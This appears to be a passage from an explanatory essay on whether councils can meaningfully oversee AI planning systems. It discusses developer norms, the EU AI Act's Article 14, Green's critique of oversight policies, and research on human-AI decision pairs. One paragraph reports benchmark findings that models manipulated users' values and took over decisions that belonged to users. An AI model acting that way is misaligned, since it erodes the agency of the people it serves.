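A system can also separate facts from value choices. For the site that could become housing or parkland, it could report the weighting of priorities at which its ranking changes, instead of recommending a plan, and let the council decide whether the city's priorities fall above or below that threshold. It could state its other assumptions in the same way. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people got better at checking and steering an AI's data analysis when it broke the work into subgoals and assumptions that they could edit. But in the study by He and colleagues, participants who edited sound plans made them worse.

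Councillors would have something to compare if the system also gave them a substantially different plan, such as repairing leaks instead of building the reservoir, and developed it as carefully as the one it recommends. Three plans that all include the reservoir and differ only in minor details would not be enough. The drawback is that two serious plans take about twice as long to review as one.

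The system might also decline to choose for people who want to avoid choosing. Developers have published related norms. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, lists "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude" among its aims. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models never to steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and in October 2025 it added a section against encouraging emotional reliance. The Model Spec also ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, which is the trade-off Kim's experiment measured.

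A norm about independent thinking is hard to apply to a plan. A mayor who asks for a ten-year plan is asking the system to do much of her thinking, and would be annoyed to get a list of questions instead. The norm makes more sense for the few choices in the plan that only the council is entitled to make.

HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon et al., 2025) gives some evidence of whether models follow such norms. In this test, language models write requests from imaginary users and grade other models' answers. One part measures whether a model leaves important decisions to the user, and another whether it avoids manipulating the user's values. Support for users' agency was low to moderate and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. The grading models may share some of the faults they were grading. In Anthropic's own data, users gave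 a thumbs up more often to conversations that could disempower them, so a developer that follows its norms may have to accept lower ratings.

### Article 14 and its critics

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and overrule their output, and stop them. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some systems.

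Many planning systems will fall outside Article 14. The Act counts AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running a water supply, but a system that advises a council on where to build a reservoir probably isn't one. Systems that decide on welfare benefits are covered, although Robodebt's division by 26 might not have counted as AI.

Awareness is also one of the weakest remedies, since the students and pilots who knew better still followed a faulty aid. Romeo and Conti cite legal research arguing that the Act doesn't adequately address automation bias. They conclude from their own review of experiments that getting users to verify outputs is more promising than explaining outputs to them. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most such cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The separation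 is important, given that Skitka's pairs gained nothing from working side by side.

Green raised a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that most of them rely on people to judge reliably when an algorithm is wrong, and that the evidence shows people can't do this. He thinks such policies do harm, because they let a government adopt a faulty or controversial system that a human will supposedly correct, and then shift the blame to that human when she doesn't. He proposed requiring an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public could then review and reject that case before the agency went ahead.

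Some scholars accept Green's evidence but think oversight can be made to work. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective if she has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control and the right intentions. The junior planner with 400 pages to approve by Friday lacks at least the first two. Laux (2023) would design oversight around distrust of the overseers, with collective decisions, limited terms and a duty to give reasons. Besides requiring human oversight, the Act requires developers to manage risks and test accuracy. A person who can't judge most of a system's outputs may still notice an unusual case, such as the farmer who has twice refused to sell.

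These replies qualify Green's argument more than they refute it, because he doesn't claim oversight is always impossible. A council could also meet his demand for evidence fairly cheaply. Before buying a planning system, it could give its staff a plan with 20 planted errors, allow them only the time they would have in practice, and count the errors they find. If they find only three, the council shouldn't tell residents that its experts will review the system's plans.

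### When more checking makes decisions worse

Even a capable reviewer can make the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever partner was better alone by 0.23.

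In experiments where people were better than the AI, the pair usually did better than either alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Where the AI was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone. On detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. The losses were mostly on decisions. Pairs did better at creating things such as text, though few of the experiments tested this. Writing a plan is partly creation and reviewing it is mostly decision, so the council's staff might contribute more by helping to draft the plan than by approving it afterwards. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have since overtaken people on many more tasks, so more pairs would now be likely to do worse than the AI alone.

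The reason is easy to see with two numbers. Suppose a share p of the system's recommendations are wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong ones, but she also replaces a share f of the right ones with something wrong. Her review leaves the plan with fewer errors only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f

If the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and she corrects half of its errors, her checking reduces the total number of errors only if she spoils less than about 5.6 per cent of its right answers. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5 per cent. Forcing her to think harder will raise d, the share of errors she corrects, but the experiment with the meals suggests that it can also raise f, the share of right answers she spoils. Once the system is reliable enough, the extra caution does more harm than good, unless the errors she catches are much more serious than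 the ones she introduces.

The council can avoid much of this by separating the right to object from the right to change the plan. If the water engineer wrongly doubts the system's estimate for the well, measuring the well again costs £2,000 and leaves the estimate unchanged, whereas replacing it with her own figure puts an error into the plan. Staff could keep the right to change figures where they do better than the system. For example, an official who has spent 20 years buying land from these farmers may well predict their sales better than the system.
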